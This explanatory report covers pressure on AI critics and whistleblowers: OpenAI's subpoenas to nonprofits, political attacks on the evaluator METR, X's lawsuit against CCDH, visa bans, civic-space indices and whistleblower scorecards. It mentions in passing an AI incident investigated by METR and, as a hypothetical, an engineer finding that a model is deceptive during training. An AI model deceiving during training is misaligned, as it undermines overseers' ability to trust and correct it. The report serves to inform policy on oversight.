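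OpenAI's demands burdened the groups even though they withheld much of what it wanted. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars. The Midas Project had taken in less than $75,000 the year before, so 60 hours of legal work at $500 an hour would have cost at least 40 per cent of that. Johnston then tried to buy legal insurance, but every insurer he approached refused, and at least one cited the dispute between OpenAI and Musk.

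The recipient of a subpoena can object in writing, which normally suspends the duty to hand over documents until the other side asks a judge to enforce the subpoena. Calvin objected, and says OpenAI never replied. A judge can also cancel a subpoena that is too broad, or make the sender pay for the burden it caused. The US Constitution also gives advocacy groups some protection. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court refused to let Alabama obtain a civil rights group's membership list, and a federal appeals court later applied similar reasoning to a campaign's internal messages. A small group may not know about these defences without a lawyer.

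Koenig's *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* (2025) reports that in August a magistrate judge, who handles matters before trial, blocked OpenAI from inquiring further into Musk's bid and any part Meta had played in it until later in the case. No judge appears to have ruled on OpenAI's subpoenas to the nonprofits. Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed with most of his questions unanswered. In 2026 OpenAI won the case because Musk had sued too late, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang agrees with Plaintiffs’ motion to get depositions* (2026).

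### Political attacks on evaluators

In 2026 METR came under political pressure over its ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The movement's donors funded much of the early work on AI safety. The attacks grew in September, after METR had reported on the Hugging Face incident and Anthropic had engaged METR to investigate similar incidents of its own.

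Some critics, including Gyges, say METR is too close to the companies. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some White House officials and AI executives think the same of the existing safety groups in general. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, who recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. METR replied that he joined after the investigation had ended. Readers are entitled to know about such a tie, though it doesn't show that any finding was wrong.

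Another complaint is that METR belongs to a movement that wants to slow the companies down. Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) calls effective altruism "cultish" and fears of AI "manufactured". The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* alleges a premeditated campaign for a government-mandated slowdown, and names METR and Encode among those involved. Its evidence includes shared donors, past jobs and accounts on an effective altruism forum. These links show that many people in AI safety know each other and draw on the same money, but people with similar views often reach similar conclusions without a plan. The article also says investor Jaan Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, while Field names Max Tegmark as its president. OpenAI itself disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so the central fact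 doesn't depend on METR's reputation.

An evaluator attacked over its ties faces no legal costs but may lose work. The White House prefers the industry to police itself, and Curi describes a race to decide which outside bodies will check it. Officials who distrust METR could favour a contractor such as Booz Allen, which already evaluates AI systems for clients. Evaluators have no legal defence against such attacks, and probably shouldn't, because criticism of their ties is also free speech. They can disclose relationships, keep staff with conflicts of interest off the cases affected, and work alongside organisations that have different funders.

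### X's lawsuits over published research

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a nonprofit that studies hate and disinformation online. In 2023 it published reports arguing that X, which Musk owns, was failing to act on hateful posts. X sued the group that July, accusing it of running a "scare campaign" to drive away advertisers.

X claimed that CCDH had broken its terms of service by *scraping*, or collecting posts with automated software. It also alleged that CCDH had violated the federal anti-hacking law by using someone else's login to reach data held by an analytics company, and that CCDH had induced others to break their contracts. X sought tens of millions of dollars, mostly for advertising it said it had lost because of the reports. It did not sue for defamation, which would have required it to show that the reports were false.

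Judge Charles Breyer dismissed X's whole case against the non-profit CCDH on 25 March 2024. Kolodny's *Lawsuit filed by Elon Musk’s X against non-profit CCDH thrown out* quotes his view that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". He found that X was seeking damages for harm to its reputation without having to prove defamation. The Knight First Amendment Institute and other civil liberties groups had filed a brief urging the court not to let companies use contract claims this way, according to the institute's *Federal Judge Dismisses Elon Musk's X Corp's Lawsuit Against Nonprofit Researchers*. X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, which does not appear to have ruled yet.

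This social media case matters most for AI because the researcher who tested a chatbot for self-harm advice also broke a company's terms, and her report might also drive customers away. If the developer sued her for the lost sales, she could point to Breyer's reasoning. But a trial judge's decision does not bind other judges, while a published Ninth Circuit ruling would bind federal courts in California. Terms of service, like a non-disparagement clause, can give a company a claim against a critic even when the critic's results are accurate.

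### Laws against SLAPPs

A *strategic lawsuit against public participation* (SLAPP) is a suit whose main purpose is to punish or silence someone for speaking on a public matter. The claimant may not expect to win, since the legal costs and worry can be enough to punish or silence the defendant.

California's anti-SLAPP law lets a defendant ask the court to strike a claim early. The defendant must first show that the claim arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue. The claimant must then show that it will probably win. If it can't, the court strikes the claim and the claimant pays the defendant's legal fees. The exchange of evidence, often the most expensive stage, normally stops while the court decides. Breyer used this law to strike X's contract claims. The law doesn't apply to federal claims, so he dismissed the hacking claim on ordinary grounds, finding that X had not described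 the kind of loss the hacking statute covers.

More than 30 states have anti-SLAPP laws of varying strength, but there is no federal one. Federal appeals courts disagree about whether the state laws apply in federal court, and the court covering Texas has held that the Texas law does not, which gives claimants a reason to choose where they sue. X filed a separate suit in Texas against Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog that had reported on advertisements appearing beside pro-Nazi posts. Since late 2024, X's terms of service have sent most disputes with users to courts in Texas. An AI developer could put a similar clause in its own terms.

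X also sued Media Matters in Ireland. A Californian judge ordered X to stop, but the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in December 2025 because Media Matters had waited too long to ask for the case to move to California (Varona 2025, *X Can Still Sue Media Matters In Ireland, 9th Circ. Rules*). A group sued in several countries needs lawyers in each, and can lose a defence by reacting slowly.

The EU adopted a directive against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs) in April 2024, and governments had until 7 May 2026 to put it into national law. It covers civil cases with a cross-border element. Defendants can ask for early dismissal of manifestly unfounded claims, and courts can make the claimant deposit money towards the defendant's costs. If a company based outside the EU brings an abusive suit in Texas against a researcher in Germany, for example, she can seek compensation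 in a German court, and German courts must refuse to enforce any resulting Texas judgment against her.

The directive would help less against a contract claim like X's. If the German researcher broke the terms of service, the company's claim may be exaggerated but not manifestly unfounded. Laws of this kind would not have helped Johnston much either, because they are mainly designed to end lawsuits and OpenAI never sued him.

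### Congressional inquiries and visa bans

Governments can burden researchers without accusing them of a crime. In 2023 a House subcommittee subpoenaed the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university programme that studied disinformation, on the theory that its research was a form of censorship. Under pressure from the inquiry and private lawsuits, the Observatory lost its funding and its leaders and wound down, according to the US District Court for the District of Columbia in *Coalition for Independent Technology Research v. Marco Rubio, et al* (2026). Courts rarely block congressional subpoenas, so recipients generally have to negotiate, comply or risk prosecution for contempt. A committee that disliked an AI evaluator's findings could use the same power.

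Visa restrictions affect foreign researchers and the Americans who work with them. In May 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a policy of restricting visas for foreigners responsible for censoring Americans. In December an internal cable told consular officers to check applicants' work histories for misinformation research, fact-checking, content moderation, compliance, or trust and safety, and to look for a reason to refuse anyone who had done such work. The cable applied to H-1B visas, which technology companies use to hire skilled staff.

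On 23 December Rubio barred five people from the country:

- Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had warned Musk that X could face penalties under EU law
- Imran Ahmed, the head of CCDH
- Clare Melford, whose Global Disinformation Index rated news sites for disinformation risk
- Josephine Ballon and Anna-Lena von Hodenberg of HateAid, a German nonprofit that helps people who suffer abuse online

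Rubio said the five had led efforts to "coerce American platforms" into suppressing American views. The announcement came less than three weeks after the European Commission fined X. Rubio had also declared Ahmed, a US permanent resident, deportable. JURIST's *US federal judge blocks deportation bid against online disinformation researcher Imran Ahmed* (2025) reports that on 25 December a judge temporarily barred the government from arresting or deporting him.

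The statute behind these bans lets the Secretary of State exclude someone whose presence could seriously harm foreign policy. It forbids excluding people for statements that would be lawful in the United States, unless the Secretary personally decides that a compelling foreign policy interest requires it. He must then notify four committees of Congress.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has about 500 members in 47 countries, including the groups Ahmed and Melford lead. It sued in March 2026, after suspending its in-person events in the United States and planning an extra summit at considerable cost to protect foreign members. Some of those members had narrowed their research or stopped speaking in public.

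On 14 July the court suspended the policy while the case continues. The government argued that the policy targeted only people who helped foreign governments censor Americans. The judge accepted that this would be a legitimate aim, and that the policy could cover an official who threatens an American platform with fines or arrests. But he found that the government had not linked the researchers and nonprofit leaders on its list to any such use of state power. He also found that the policy probably violated the First Amendment, because it burdened people who favour more content moderation but not those who favour less. The ruling is preliminary and did not review the individual bans, so it did not by itself let any of the five back in.

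The government's reasons concerned social media, but the policy could have reached people who work on AI safety. AI companies also employ trust and safety staff, and building a chatbot's filters might have counted against an engineer's visa application. CCDH also tests chatbots, and in August 2025 it reported that more than half of 1,200 ChatGPT answers to researchers posing as 13-year-olds were harmful, including some about self-harm. Rubio did not cite that work. Still, a foreign researcher planning a similar test, or a British evaluator due to spend months at a developer's San Francisco offices, would have had reason to wonder whether the next list might include people like them.

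## Country indices of civic space and what they show about technology

Subpoenas, lawsuits and visa bans work through a country's courts and officials, so a critic of AI companies is safer in some countries than in others. *Civic space* is people's freedom, in law and in practice, to associate, assemble and speak on public matters. Several organisations score countries on all or part of it, each using a *composite index*, which combines several indicators into one score under stated weights. These scores clearly separate China from France, but they are a poor guide to whether an engineer can safely report a dangerous model.

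### How four indices are made

| Index | What it scores | Who judges | How they handle uncertainty | Latest edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIVICUS Monitor | Freedom to associate, assemble and speak in 198 countries and territories, from 1 to 100 | CIVICUS, its research partners and outside analysts | They combine several sources so that no single one dominates | December 2025 |
| V-Dem core civil society index | How freely civil society organisations can form and work, from 0 to 1 | Country experts, mostly academics | A statistical model gives a range around each score | March 2026 |
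| Academic Freedom Index | Freedom of universities and scholars in 179 countries and territories, from 0 to 1 | 2,329 country experts | The same kind of model as V-Dem's | March 2026 |
| Freedom on the Net | Internet freedom in 38 countries, from 0 to 100 | Freedom House staff, with outside experts | Experts review the scores | October 2026 |

CIVICUS is a global alliance of nonprofits and activists. More than 20 organisations send it regular reports, which its analysts check and sort by type of violation, perpetrator and victim. They recorded 3,120 violations between November 2024 and October 2025, nearly half of them concerning freedom of expression, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Libertà e diritti civili in calo a livello globale* (2026). CIVICUS Monitor combines this work with outside analyses to score each country, then places it in one of five categories: open, narrowed, obstructed,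 repressed or closed. Each category spans about 20 points, so two countries in the same category can have quite different scores, and a country near the edge can change category after a small drop in its score.

Il Sole 24 Ore reports that only 7.2 per cent of the world's people live in countries whose civic space is rated open or narrowed, 7.5 percentage points fewer than a year earlier. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people, so its move from narrowed to obstructed accounts for more than half of the fall. The same drop in its score would have contributed nothing to the fall if the country had stayed in the narrowed category.

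V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, bases its core civil society index on experts' judgements of how far a government controls which organisations may exist, how far it represses them, and how freely people take part in them. Experts rate repression on a five-point scale, from severe to none. Averaging their ratings would be misleading, because one expert may call "moderate" what another calls "weak".

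V-Dem's model therefore assumes that each country has a true level of repression in each year, which nobody observes directly. Each expert perceives that level with some error, and has personal cut-off points for turning it into one of the five answers. The model estimates the true levels, the errors and the cut-off points together, and gives less weight to experts whose answers are erratic. Some experts rate several countries or the same invented examples, which helps put strict and lenient judges on one scale. As V-Dem explains, a second step called Bayesian factor analysis then combines the estimates into an index by finding the single underlying trait that best accounts for them. The model can correct for an expert who is harsher than the others, but not for something they all overlook.

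The Academic Freedom Index applies the same method to universities. Its five indicators are freedom to research and teach, freedom to exchange and publish work, institutional autonomy, campus integrity, and freedom of academic and cultural expression. The data go back to 1900 and include more than a million individual judgements, according to *The Autonomy of Universities in the USA Falls Far Behind Peer Group* (2026) from FAU, the German university that helps run the index. The Academic Freedom Index (2026) counts a country as having changed only if its score moved by at least 0.1 and the ranges around the old and new scores do not overlap. By that rule, 50 countries have declined over ten years and nine have improved.

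Freedom House, an American nonprofit, scores countries on 21 questions for *Freedom on the Net*. A country can get up to 25 points for access to the internet, 35 for the absence of limits on content and 40 for users' rights. Countries with 70 or more points are rated "free", and those with less than 40 "not free". Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net Research Methodology* explains that the scores also reflect what technology companies do.

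Until 2024, Freedom House trained at least one outside researcher or organisation to write about each country and propose scores, which participants in regional meetings then debated. For the 2025 edition, citing budget constraints, it had its own staff score all 72 countries and consulted independent experts about most of them. The United States lost three points in that edition. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, attributes the loss to restrictions on civic space, which is plausible, but the change in who did the scoring may also have contributed.

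*Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1 per cent of the world's internet users live in countries rated free. This widely quoted figure is easy to misread because Freedom House paused its coverage of 34 countries in 2026. The 38 countries it still covers contain only about 71 per cent of users, according to *ইন্টারনেট স্বাধীনতায় বাংলাদেশের উন্নতি, গণমাধ্যম নিয়ে উদ্বেগ*, an article in the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. The other 29 per cent have no rating, and some of them surely live in free countries. Among users in rated countries, nearly 13 per cent live in countries rated free.

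### Six countries

| Country | CIVICUS Monitor, 2025 | Freedom on the Net, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Obstructed | 73, free |
| United Kingdom | Obstructed | 75, free |
| France | Obstructed | 75, free |
| China | Closed | 9, not free |
| India | Repressed | 50, partly free |
| South Korea | Narrowed | 66, partly free (2024 edition) |

Bianet's *Türkiye internet özgürlüğünde Avrupa’nın son sırasında* also reports the internet scores for Britain, France and China, and Prothom Alo reports India's. The two-point gap between the United States and Britain is too small to mean much.

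The most striking recent change in academic freedom is in the United States, where the score for university autonomy fell from 3.3 in 2019 to 1.7 in 2025 on a scale of 0 to 4, according to Scientific American. The Volkswagen Foundation, which funds the Academic Freedom Index, says that coercive federal actions caused most of the latest drop, but that the decline began in 2020 with measures by individual states. In Chemistry World's *Academic freedom slides globally, as it takes a nosedive in the US*, Angelo Panaro, who worked on the 2026 update, says Britain is also among the liberal democracies on a downward trend. The Wire describes India's loss of autonomy as gradual but sustained. France does better. In the EU, only Greece, Romania and Hungary score below the Netherlands' 0.76, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Academic Freedom Index*.

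These figures matter for AI because many independent researchers work at universities. They are little help in assessing the constraints on METR or Apollo, which are not universities, and no help in assessing those on an engineer at OpenAI.

### Why France is both free and obstructed

CIVICUS puts France in the third of its five categories, while Freedom House rates it free. Neither rating is obviously wrong, because the two organisations measure different things.

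CIVICUS downgraded France over growing restrictions on peaceful protest and free speech, and over the misuse of laws to dissolve nonprofits and intimidate activists, according to the Latvian news report *Жители Латвии, оказывается, пользуются таким благом, которое редко где встречается в мире* (Jauns.lv). Most of this happens offline. Only one of the 21 questions in Freedom on the Net, worth six points, directly concerns people's ability to organise and campaign, and it is limited to doing so online, so police breaking up a march in Paris may not change France's score.

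France also gets many points for things that CIVICUS doesn't measure. Freedom House's *France* breaks down the 2025 score of 76 out of 100. France got 23 of the 25 points for access, which depend partly on how fast, cheap and widespread the internet is, and 29 of the 35 for content. It got only 24 of the 40 for users' rights, or 60 per cent, and a score of 60 per cent overall would have made the country "partly free".

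A restriction on protest can also lower a country's internet freedom score if it affects online activity. Freedom House's *United Kingdom* explains that the country's internet score slipped because the authorities charged people with terrorism offences for arranging meetings on Zoom. Charges over in-person meetings would have been far more relevant to CIVICUS's index than to Freedom on the Net.

### Attempts to cover technology and AI

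All four indices score countries, and none of their publishers scores civic space in the AI industry separately. The Academic Freedom Index is the closest in design because it applies V-Dem's method to a single sector. It suggests that experts could rate the freedom of people who check AI companies in the same way, if enough of them knew the subject.

Freedom on the Net is the index closest to this subject. It now assesses whether laws force generative AI systems to restrict lawful material, and its 2026 edition examines recent rules on AI. For example, a new law in the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí bans the deliberate spread of disinformation made with AI. Vesteinsson reports that in May 2026 the authorities used it to detain two online journalists, apparently for reporting on a video in which a gang accused the governor of corruption. The governor said the video was AI-generated. In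 India, new rules on labelling synthetic content also cut the time platforms have to remove content the authorities flag from 36 hours to three.

These findings cover how governments restrict speech in the name of controlling AI. Such laws could affect someone testing a chatbot, but the questions don't cover whether she may keep her account or see an unreleased model.

V-Dem's sister survey, the Digital Society Project, has asked country experts about internet shutdowns, online censorship and misinformation since 2019. Experts are also asked how far powerful people misuse defamation and copyright law to censor political speech online, which is more relevant to outside critics than most of the survey's questions. X used a similar tactic when it sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, but it relied on contract law, which the question doesn't mention.

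The AI and Democratic Values Index, from the Center for AI and Digital Policy in Washington, grades countries' AI policies on about a dozen questions. One concerns respect for the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and graders have drawn on general assessments such as Freedom House's to answer it. The index therefore partly reflects civic freedom, but only in the country as a whole.

Ranking Digital Rights, a research programme that published its first index in 2015, scores companies instead. It checks their published policies on privacy and freedom of expression, and even asks whether employees have a whistleblowing programme for concerns about users' rights. That is much closer to the subject, but published policies can be a weak guide to conduct. Twitter came first among the large platforms in the 2022 ranking. Elon Musk bought it that October, renamed it X, and by the next summer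 was suing researchers who had criticised it. (Scorecards of AI companies' safety practices are a separate effort.)

### What a national score leaves out

During the 12 months that Freedom on the Net 2026 covers, OpenAI subpoenaed nonprofits that had criticised it, the State Department barred five foreign critics of online platforms, and Sarah Wynn-Williams remained under an order not to criticise Meta. The American score stayed at 73. That is reasonable, because Freedom House is trying to describe what several hundred million people can do online, and a private company's treatment of a few critics hardly affects that, even if those critics are among the few people checking the company.

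Employees are an even smaller group. If 17,000 Americans have inside knowledge of the most capable models, which is probably a generous estimate, they make up about one in 10,000 American workers. Even if their employers dismissed everyone who spoke to an outside evaluator, an expert rating civil society across the whole country could reasonably leave the rating unchanged.

A single national score also hides differences between states. California protects some warnings about catastrophic risks even when no law has been broken, and many other states do not. In Freedom House's own material, Vesteinsson counts 19 US states that had passed age-check laws for social media by June 2026, though lawsuits had paused most of them. Utah now also requires adult websites to check for visitors who hide their location. The same score of 73 covers people in Utah and people in states without such laws.

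Contracts also make country ratings harder to apply to individuals, because they still bind people who travel abroad. Wynn-Williams's American severance agreement kept her silent at a festival in Wales, where the other speakers were free to discuss her case, but Britain's rating is the same for all of them.

A country with a better rating can even give some AI whistleblowers less protection. CIVICUS rates Japan open and Britain obstructed, and on its evidence Japan is the better country in which to organise a demonstration. But Britain's whistleblower law can protect someone who warns about a dangerous but lawful model, and Japan's does not.

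### The limit set by courts and free speech

Defenders of national scores can reply that these private constraints operate only within limits that the state sets. Companies can sue, but a judge threw out X's case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. The three researchers OpenAI dismissed were able to criticise it publicly. A court suspended the visa policy that threatened foreign researchers. In China, which scores 9, critics could not count on these protections, and an engineer may have more to fear from secrecy laws than from her contract.

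This reply is right about the comparison between China and the democracies. It also suggests looking at the parts of a score that concern courts and penalties for speech rather than at the total score. In Freedom on the Net, the question on constitutional rights and the independence of judges is worth only six points out of 100, the same as the question on the speed and quality of internet connections.

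The link between a country's civic space score and how freely company staff can speak is weaker among democracies. Independent courts also enforce contracts, as Wynn-Williams found when she challenged her arbitration. A country can therefore have good courts and strong rights against the government while its companies lawfully silence their own staff.

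## Scoring the constraints on AI oversight across countries and companies

National scores miss most of what AI companies do to their critics, so a few groups have scored the companies. Lawyers have also compared whistleblower laws by what happens to the people who rely on them. None of these scorecards covers both the companies and the law.

### Scorecards of companies

In 2024 Longpre and colleagues scored seven developers on eight policies that matter to outside testers, giving each a full mark, a half mark or nothing. No developer got a full mark for a legal safe harbor, or for telling users exactly why it blocked a prompt. Only OpenAI and Meta gave access to anything beyond finished answers. OpenAI showed its model's scores for the five most likely next words, and Meta released Llama's weights. Although such policies are easy to look up, the scorecard is not quite consistent. Its table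 shows Cohere giving researchers some access, but the written key lists only OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria, from 0 to 100 per cent. One criterion, "speak-up culture", is whether the framework lets staff report breaches safely. Anthropic and G42, an Emirati company, got 90 per cent, Microsoft and xAI 75, and OpenAI 25. Nearly all the others got 10 or less. The study discloses that SaferAI, the nonprofit behind it, had helped G42 write its framework. OpenAI scored low partly because the study covered only the frameworks, and OpenAI keeps its whistleblowing rules in a separate document. All 12 companies scored zero on a criterion that matters more to outside evaluators, a promise to let them write their reports without interference.

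The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, has the most detailed scores for whistleblowing policies. The Institute took most of its 29 items from an international standard for whistleblowing systems (ISO 37002), business guidelines and the EU Whistleblower Directive, and added some about AI. It scored each item from 0 to 10, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire, and gave zero where it had no information. The overall score is the average of five category averages.

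In *AI Companies*, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) rates companies only on openness. Level 0 means a company has said little more than that it has a policy, Level 1 means it has published the policy, and Level 2 means it also publishes evidence of how well the policy works.

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, speak-up item | Future of Life Institute, policy quality out of 10 | AIWI, openness |
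|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 90% | 5.7 | Level 0, now out of date |
| Google DeepMind | 10% or less | 5.6 | Level 0 |
| OpenAI | 25% | 5.4 | Level 1 |
| Meta | 10% or less | 4.7 | Level 0 |
| xAI | 75% | 1.0 | Level 0 |

xAI looks good or terrible depending on the column. Its framework promises that staff may go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety, which satisfies a question about commitments. The Institute also asks who investigates a report and how soon the reporter hears back, and xAI has disclosed little about either. Google has no public whistleblowing policy, but it answered the questionnaire, so it gets most of the credit a published policy would have earned.

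The gaps between the top three are too small to matter. The Institute gave Google 10 on each of the four AI items but printed 9 as their average. With an average of 10, Google would score about 5.8 overall and replace Anthropic in first place.

Scores on individual items can be more useful than the averages. In July the Institute gave OpenAI zero for protecting staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies, and gave Anthropic and Google 10. About three months later OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom said the company had told him he spoke too much to such organisations. An engineer choosing an employer would have learned more from that zero than from the 5.4 average.

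The Institute also describes each company's record with whistleblowers, and a panel of experts considers this when grading the company's governance as a whole. Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google a C− and Meta a D+. Each expert decides how much weight to give each kind of evidence. One of the seven panellists, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. The Institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers cannot tell whether she graded OpenAI.

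AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reviews one company's policy in detail. OpenAI's policy grew from three pages to 13 in January 2026. It now promises to acknowledge a report within two business days and to give an update within 30. The company will also check on the reporter 30 to 45 days after closing a retaliation case. AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted eight of its 13 recommendations, including three of the five it considered critical. It found no way to appeal, no published measure of whether the system works, and no sign that employees could enforce the promises in court. OpenAI told AIWI that it had begun the revision before it received the recommendations.

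### Whistleblower laws in court

A whistleblowing law can be strong on paper and still help few people. *Are Whistleblowing Laws Working?* (2021), by the International Bar Association and the Government Accountability Project, compared 37 countries' laws with 20 criteria for good protection, then searched for decided cases. It found few or none in more than half of the countries, even though the laws were in force. Where courts had ruled, whistleblowers won roughly a fifth of the time.

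That fraction is hard to interpret. Employers may settle their weakest cases, leaving the courts with those that workers were likely to lose. A low rate could also mean that many claims lack merit. But the lack of cases matters, because a worker deciding whether to report can't find out how a judge would read the law. SB 53 has the same problem, since no court has yet decided who counts as a "covered employee".

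### A small index of law and practice

The index below is an illustration of how a combined score might work, and its numbers are rough judgements. It has four dimensions:

- **Freedom to test:** can an outsider probe a released model without punishment?
- **Access:** can an outside examiner see what the public cannot?
- **Freedom to disclose:** can a worker warn others about a dangerous model that breaks no law?
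- **Remedy for retaliation:** if the company punishes her for it, can she get her job or money back?

Each dimension has one score for the law as written and one for practice, in steps of 0.25. For the law, 1 means a clear right that covers nearly everyone concerned, and 0 means no right. For practice, 1 means that people routinely do the activity in question without harm, and 0 means that they cannot, or that the known attempts ended badly. An asterisk marks a score that rests on a neighbouring field because there is no directly relevant case. Texas represents the American states without a frontier AI law, and Ireland represents the EU.

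| Indicator | California | Texas | Ireland | Britain | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, law | 0.5, *Van Buren* | 0.5, *Van Buren* | 0.5, Irish hacking law | 0.25, Computer Misuse Act | 0.25, vulnerability rules |
| Test, practice | 0.5, Longpre and colleagues | 0.5, Longpre and colleagues | 0.5, Longpre and colleagues | 0.5, Longpre and colleagues | 0.5*, Longpre and colleagues |
| Access, law | 0.25, SB 53 | 0, Texas AI act | 0.75, EU AI Act | 0, Charnock and colleagues | 0.25, generative AI rules |
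| Access, practice | 0.5, METR's terms at Anthropic | 0.25*, Charnock and colleagues | 0.25, European Commission | 0.5, Charnock and colleagues | 0*, Future of Life Institute |
| Disclose, law | 0.5, SB 53 | 0.25, Bullock and Arnold | 0.75, Protected Disclosures Act | 0.5, Employment Rights Act | 0, state secrets law |
| Disclose, practice | 0.25, dismissed researchers' letter | 0.25*, *A Right to Warn* | 0.5*, Koivula and Koch | 0.25, Wynn-Williams's complaint | 0, Future of Life Institute |
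| Remedy, law | 0.75, SB 53 | 0.25, *Sabine Pilot* | 1, Protected Disclosures Act | 0.75, Employment Rights Act | 0.25, Labour Contract Law |
| Remedy, practice | 0.25*, International Bar Association | 0.25*, International Bar Association | 0.25*, International Bar Association | 0.25, Future of Life Institute | 0, Future of Life Institute |

Ireland's hacking offence does not cover people with a "reasonable excuse", while Britain's has no such exception. China's 2021 rules on software vulnerabilities generally forbid people to publish a flaw before the maker has fixed it or to send unpublished flaws abroad. The practice scores for testing are the same everywhere because companies apply the same terms of service worldwide. Chinese developers release the weights of many models, and anyone can test those without an account.

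China's rules on generative AI require companies to help officials with inspections but give independent researchers no access. The Texas AI act, in force since January 2026, lets the state's attorney general request descriptions of a system but gives nobody access to the model. China scores zero for practice because its three companies in the Institute's index got failing grades for risk assessment, which covers outside testing. Companies that test without publishing anything would get the same grade.

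On disclosure, Bullock and Arnold (2025) report the criticism that ordinary American whistleblower laws are too narrow for AI, and Texas has not added to those laws. In *Sabine Pilot v. Hauck* (1985), the Texas Supreme Court let private-sector workers sue over a dismissal only if the employer had fired them for refusing to commit a crime. That ruling would not protect a worker who warned about a lawful model.

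Some of the evidence on practice is very thin. In 2021 Alibaba dismissed an employee who had publicly accused a manager and a client of sexual assault, along with ten colleagues who had publicised the accusation inside the company. Two of China's zero scores rest on that one case, which had nothing to do with AI. Britain's score for remedies relies on the case of Victoria Woodall, a Google sales employee in London who claimed that the company had punished her for reporting a manager. She lost, and the tribunal may well have been right to rule against her.

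### Two ways to average

Let x₁ to x₄ be the four dimension scores and w₁ to w₄ their weights, which add up to 1. The weighted arithmetic mean is

A = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + w₄x₄

and the weighted geometric mean is

G = x₁^w₁ × x₂^w₂ × x₃^w₃ × x₄^w₄

Suppose one country scores 0.9 on testing, access and disclosure but 0.1 on remedies, and another scores 0.65 on all four. With equal weights, the first country ranks higher by arithmetic mean (0.70 to 0.65) but lower by geometric mean (0.52 to 0.65).

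The geometric mean suits these constraints better, because strength in one dimension often can't make up for weakness in another. In the uneven country, the law lets an engineer report a dangerous model, but her employer can ruin her for it, so she will probably keep quiet. Better terms for chatbot testers would not change her mind, but under the arithmetic mean they could fully offset her weak protection against retaliation.

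Strength in one dimension can partly offset weakness in another, though. An embedded evaluator with good access may find what a frightened engineer won't report, so problems may still come to light in a country with bad remedies. Scoring each country by its weakest dimension would ignore this and give the uneven country 0.1. The geometric mean is a reasonable compromise.

The result also depends on the weights. The arithmetic mean favours the uneven country only if remedies for retaliation have less than about 31 per cent of the weight. Under the geometric mean, that threshold falls to about 15 per cent. Anyone who gives these remedies a third or more of the weight would therefore prefer the even country under either formula.

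The next table applies both formulas, with equal weights, to the five places. Each dimension score is the average of law and practice.

| Place | Test | Access | Disclose | Remedy | Arithmetic | Geometric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| California | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.43 |
| Britain | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
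| Texas | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| China | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.16 | 0 |

The choice of formula does not change the order here. Ireland scores at least as high as California in every dimension, so no set of weights can put California ahead. California likewise scores at least as high as Britain in every dimension, and Texas at least as high as China. Texas can overtake Britain, but only with weights that few people would choose. Freedom to test would need more than 57 per cent of the weight under the arithmetic mean, or more than 67 per cent under the geometric mean, with the rest shared equally among the other dimensions.

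A weakness of the geometric mean is that a single zero makes the whole result zero, whatever the other scores are, as happens with China. Replacing China's zero with 0.05 would raise its result to 0.13, and replacing it with 0.01 would raise it to 0.09, but the evidence gives no reason to prefer either number.

### Law on paper and law in practice

Ireland's lead comes entirely from its statutes. On law alone, Ireland averages 0.75, California 0.50 and Britain 0.38, while on practice alone all three average 0.38. That tie depends on a guess, because Ireland gets 0.5 for disclosure in practice although nobody has published a case of an AI worker there speaking out. If that score were 0.25, as in California, Ireland would fall behind the other two on practice.

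Averaging law and practice also lets a good statute offset a bad record. A stricter alternative is to use the lower of the two scores in each dimension. The arithmetic means then become 0.38 for Ireland, 0.31 for California, 0.25 for Texas, 0.19 for Britain and 0.06 for China. Britain drops below Texas because its law on remedies no longer offsets its record. This choice affects the ranking more than any reasonable change to the weights.

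The uncertain entries matter less. Moving every score with an asterisk up or down by 0.25 leaves Ireland between 0.50 and 0.63, and California between 0.41 and 0.47. Texas could at most tie with Britain. But this test covers only the scores marked as uncertain, and the others may be wrong too.

The index also gives a constraint the same weight wherever it applies. Of the five whistleblower laws, Ireland's is the best for an engineer who discovers during training that a model is deceptive, but that engineer probably works in San Francisco. To measure how well the world checks AI companies, the index would have to weight each place by how many people there see unreleased models, which companies don't publish.

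### Why the evidence is hard to score

Too few AI workers have brought retaliation claims to estimate with much precision how often they win. If five sued and one won, the rate would be 20 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. Adding cases from other industries, as the International Bar Association's study allows, gives a more stable estimate, but it may not apply to engineers whose evidence consists of trade secrets.

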